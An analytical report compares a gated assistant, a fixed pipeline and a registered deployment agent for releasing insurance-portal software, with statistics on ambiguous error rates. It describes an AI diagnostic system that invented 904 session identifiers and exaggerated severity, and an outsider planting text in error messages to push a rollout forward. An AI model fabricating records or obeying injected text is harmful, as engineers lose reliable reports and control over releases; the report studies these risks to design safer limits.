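Anthropic's playbook describes the gated assistant. Anthropic wants the workflow that wrote and tested a change to also be able to release it and roll it back. Each unattended run acts under the agent's own identity, so the log separates its actions from those of the engineer who started it. A run with its own identity, tool list and token is already close to a separate agent. But the model that makes the release may also have spent the past hour reading wiki pages and error messages.

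The fixed pipeline comes from Ping Identity, which sells login software and advises customers on changing its configuration. *Managing Production Environments* strongly discourages letting agents manage production directly, because they might respond differently to the same situation. An agent may still start a pipeline run, monitor it, retry it after a temporary fault, and promote a configuration from staging to production. The pipeline holds the production credentials and applies a change only after a person or an automated check approves it. Ping Identity also advises against using MCP servers for the step that changes live systems, though Anthropic's example uses them for that step.

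The table assumes that the production server checks the change ticket in all three designs, so no agent can release an unapproved version. The costs are inferred from the parts each design needs.

| | Gated assistant | Fixed pipeline | Registered deployment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the production credential | The assistant's session, or a proxy that serves it | The pipeline | A proxy that serves only the deployment agent |
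| What a misled model could do | Release an approved version at a bad moment; roll back a good one; copy the token if its session holds it | Start or repeat approved runs; propose a change with a hidden fault | The same releases and rollbacks as the gated assistant, but without access to other systems |
| Who can exercise judgment during a rollout | The assistant | Nobody, unless the pipeline pauses and calls a person | The deployment agent |
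| What it costs to run | Model use for each release; upkeep of the gate; a new review whenever the assistant changes | Machine time; upkeep of the scripts | Model use; upkeep of the gate; a second agent's record, owner, credentials and reviews |

### One assistant with broad access

An assistant with access to many systems has more information about each problem. Anthropic found that every system it connected to Claude made the others more useful, because Claude could combine a Slack thread, a document, a ticket and a database query in one answer. A deployment agent that accepts only an application, a version and a ticket number can't use most of that information.

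Every, a technology publication, describes a case at OpenAI. One night, a coding agent on a researcher's laptop posted in Slack that a data export had failed. The researcher and the engineer on call were asleep. The agent already had access to the tools and internal systems it needed, so it diagnosed the fault, tried several fixes and had the data ready by morning. If it had needed another agent's permission for each step, the researcher might have found a pending request in the morning instead of the data.

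But the agent was repairing a data export, not releasing software to customers, and Anthropic's example involves only reading. Both examples support letting an assistant read widely more strongly than they support giving it production rights.

Broad access also creates work for the teams that own the systems. An OpenAI team let approved colleagues query the export system through the coding agent. Within a couple of weeks, these queries accounted for more than half of the system's use, and the team had to deal with undocumented cases. Emma Tang, head of OpenAI's data platform team, said of the apps that colleagues build with AI, "Nobody owns it anymore except us."

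*Akuity gives AI agents a governed path into production* (Riley, 2026) describes a compromise from Akuity, a software delivery company. Its product runs each request with the permissions of whoever connected the agent, but a separate policy can block sensitive production actions that this person could otherwise take. People and agents face the same approval gates. An engineer at Major League Baseball, an early user, said the product found more than 100 degraded applications within hours and traced one systemic fault in under ten minutes. This evidence is again about diagnosis, and it comes from the product's launch.

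Anthropic also plans to let a user approve a single sensitive action in Claude Tag without permanently widening the agent's access. At the insurer, that approval would have to come from Karl Lindqvist, the release manager.

### A pipeline that agents can start but not change

Nobody can persuade a fixed pipeline to make a release. The insurer can also test it by running it repeatedly with the same inputs, which is much less informative with a model. Ruth Adler would lose little, because the general assistant could still start the pipeline for her and report the result.

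An agent can also diagnose a fault and ask the pipeline to fix it. In Ping Identity's example, an agent notices rising login errors, reads the logs, compares recent changes with a working environment and concludes that a faulty deployment is probably to blame. It asks the pipeline to restore the last good configuration, then checks whether the errors have stopped. Ping Identity describes this rollback as fully deterministic, which is true of how the pipeline carries it out, but a model decides that the rollback is needed.

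In the example, the rollback also goes through the standard review gate. Because the insurer approves rollbacks in advance, it would have to exempt them from any step that waits for a person.

The design also relies heavily on reviewing changes before they enter the pipeline, because Ping Identity warns that an agent can write a plausible configuration with subtle errors. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, cites a survey of 200 engineering leaders by New Relic, which sells monitoring software. At the time of review, 94% considered AI-generated code better than human-written code, yet 78% reported more production incidents traceable to it. The post acknowledges that the survey did not follow individual changes from review to failure. Still, if reviewers are missing faults, the rollout is the next chance to catch them.

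Of the three designs, the fixed pipeline has the best evidence of use. At Abnormal, a security company, agents investigate customers' bug reports and write fixes. A person approves each merge, and the regular deployment process puts the code into production. Abnormal's *How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs* reports more than 360 merged fixes since late April.

paddo also reports a claim by the chief executive of Vercel, a web hosting company, in June 2026. Vercel was handling about six million deployments a day, and coding agents triggered more than half, up from under 3% six months earlier. The count includes previews, which are temporary copies for trying out a change, so it doesn't show how many of these deployments reached customers.

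### Agents that follow a release at OpenAI

OpenAI reportedly has an agent that follows changes into production. *Deployment*, a wiki page, cites an article in the software newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, which interviewed OpenAI staff about how the company builds software with agents. According to the page, the rollout agent follows a change only after a person has approved it for production. Approval also comes first at the insurer. But this one detail is secondhand, and the page does not specify whether the agent can stop a rollout, which credentials it uses or who owns it, so the page is weak evidence for a separately registered deployment agent.

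OpenAI has described a related system, the Performance Factory, in more detail. When an alert indicates that ChatGPT has slowed down, an agent investigates, records its findings and proposes a fix for an engineer to review. After deployment, another agent checks whether performance has returned to normal. In just over three months, the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the root cause in over 600. This shows that agents can do useful work before and after a release without making the release themselves.

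### Test one: a routine release

Suppose Lindqvist approves version 4f2c9e1 and the portal's error rate stays at its usual 0.2% after the release. All three designs put the same version into production at about the same time. The fixed checks already determine whether the version should go live and stay live, so a second model can't improve the decision and could get it wrong.

Models make such mistakes even without an attacker. *AURA* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that diagnoses problems in recommendation software. In an early run, the system filled its records with 904 invented session identifiers, formatted to look real. It also exaggerated the severity of problems because the model guessed how many sessions they affected. The developers then began checking the model's output at every stage. A deployment agent that guessed its error counts could roll back a healthy version.

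For a routine release, the fixed pipeline is the better design. It enforces the same limits with fewer parts that can go wrong.

### Test two: an ambiguous error rate

To test a model's judgment, the insurer needs a rollout that can be stopped partway. Anthropic's release tool doesn't allow this, because it returns only after the rollout has finished. Suppose the insurer changes the tool to send 4f2c9e1 a tenth of the portal's traffic first, and adds a way to pause the rollout at that point.

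In the first five minutes, the new version handles 400 claim status requests and 3 of them fail. That is 0.75%, nearly four times the usual rate of 0.2% but below the 1% limit. A healthy version, with a true error rate at the usual level, would produce three or more failures about 5% of the time. If the portal had ten endpoints with similar traffic, at least one would look this bad in about 38% of healthy releases. Rolling back each time would withdraw many good versions.

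A fixed program can handle much of this by waiting. It could pause the rollout for another 15 minutes, until the new version had handled 1,600 requests. If the error rate stayed at 0.75%, 12 of those requests would have failed, which would happen with a healthy version only about once in 8,000 releases. Nine more requests would fail during the wait, and the program would not use a model.

A model that read the error messages and the code could look for the cause of the errors instead of just waiting. If all the failures came from customers uploading photos, and 4f2c9e1 had changed the upload code, the model could stop the rollout after five minutes instead of 20. If they all came from one automated script sending malformed requests, the model might recognize that the script was at fault, whereas the fixed rule would withdraw a good version after 20 minutes.

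The deployment agent cannot do this as registered, because it receives only the error rate and so has no more information about the errors than the fixed program has. If Joan Petrie, its owner, lets it read the error messages, an outsider can send a request containing a sentence that says the errors are expected and the rollout should continue.

The insurer can get most of the benefit by letting the model pause a rollout but never continue one past a fixed limit. A misled model could then delay a release but couldn't force a bad one through. The production server can enforce this by rejecting every request from the model's account except a pause. Because a pause could also delay an urgent security fix, the server should alert the engineer on call, who can lift the pause.

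Baqar and colleagues handle uncertainty differently. Their agent attaches a confidence score to each recommendation, and decisions that score below a set minimum, such as 0.8, go to a person. Their sample code checks this score before it checks the hard limits, so if the error rate had clearly passed its limit but the model was unsure what to do, the rollback would wait for a person. The insurer should check the hard limits first and be wary of the score, since a model that invents session identifiers may also overstate its confidence.

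Some faults would get past both the program and the model. In the talk *Keeping ChatGPT Fast as AI Development Accelerates*, Spier, the head of ChatGPT's performance team, points out that a small slowdown may make no visible difference between one release and the next, but many together can make the product too slow. Finding such slowdowns requires monitoring over weeks.

### What a separate owner adds

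A pipeline, like a separate agent, can have an owner who sets its rules independently of whoever runs the general assistant. Petrie could own the insurer's pipeline, control changes to its scripts and set its error limits without registering an agent.

Separate ownership is more useful when the alternative is the gated assistant. When the company moves its general assistant to a new model, everything the assistant does changes at once, including its releases. Petrie could keep a separate agent on the old model until she had tested the new one. *AURA* describes a similar precaution, in which the developers test their prompts against historical results before a model upgrade. Petrie could replay past rollouts, including some that went wrong, and compare the new model's decisions with what the engineers did.

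Tang hopes for something similar at OpenAI, where teams would supply agents that use the teams' expertise to review changes affecting their systems. She also hopes other agents will eventually monitor live systems around the clock and isolate problems before they spread.

### Cost and delay

No published figures show what any of the three designs costs to run. Sentry's *We have a Slopware Factory* gives a rough idea of model costs. An agent at Sentry, a software monitoring company, removed an unwanted experimental feature for $1.32 and five minutes of an employee's time. That was a small code change, not a deployment, but even if a deployment cost ten times as much, 20 releases a month would cost $264. The larger expense is probably the staff time to review the second agent, maintain its credentials and test it after each model upgrade.

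A second agent would add little delay either, because most of the delay comes from waiting for people and scheduled deployments. Abnormal published the times for one bug in September:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | A support engineer reports the bug |
| 09:02 | The agent posts its research and three possible fixes |
| 12:29 | The agent attaches a plan |
| 12:38 | An engineer marks the finished change as ready, after an agent wrote it in under eight minutes |
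| 12:40 | The first engineer approves |
| 13:34 | A second engineer approves, and the change merges a minute later |
| 16:06 | The first engineer closes the ticket, after the regular deployment |

The initial research and the coding took less than 22 minutes of the 7 hours and 18 minutes. The second approval took 54 minutes to arrive, and the ticket was closed two and a half hours after the merge. A faster deployment agent could have shortened only the time between the merge and the closing of the ticket, and a more frequent pipeline schedule could have shortened it too.

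Reviews cause similar waits elsewhere. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first code review was often several hours. The company responded by adding its AI reviewers to the existing pipeline.

### What the insurer should build

For the claims portal, the insurer should start with a fixed pipeline and let the general assistant trigger it. If ambiguous rollouts become common, the insurer can add a separate agent that reads the logs and is allowed to pause a rollout but make no other changes. That agent should have its own registry record and owner, because even a pause affects customers.

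Whether a separate agent is worth having depends heavily on the number of releases. By the ten-endpoint estimate, an insurer that released four versions a week would see one or two unnecessary pauses a week, and an engineer could look into each one. At 50 releases a day, there would be about 19 unnecessary pauses a day, and an agent that could explain most of them would save a lot of work.

An agent that can also release and roll back software is worth having when rollouts are frequent, faults are hard to catch with a fixed limit, and waiting for a person does more harm than an occasional wrong decision. The insurer should see evidence from its own rollouts before giving the agent those rights. Baqar and colleagues propose granting the highest level of autonomy after 100 deployments with a 95% success rate and no policy violations. This is a fairly weak test of safety, because an agent that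 broke the policy in 1% of deployments would still have a 37% chance of completing 100 without a violation.
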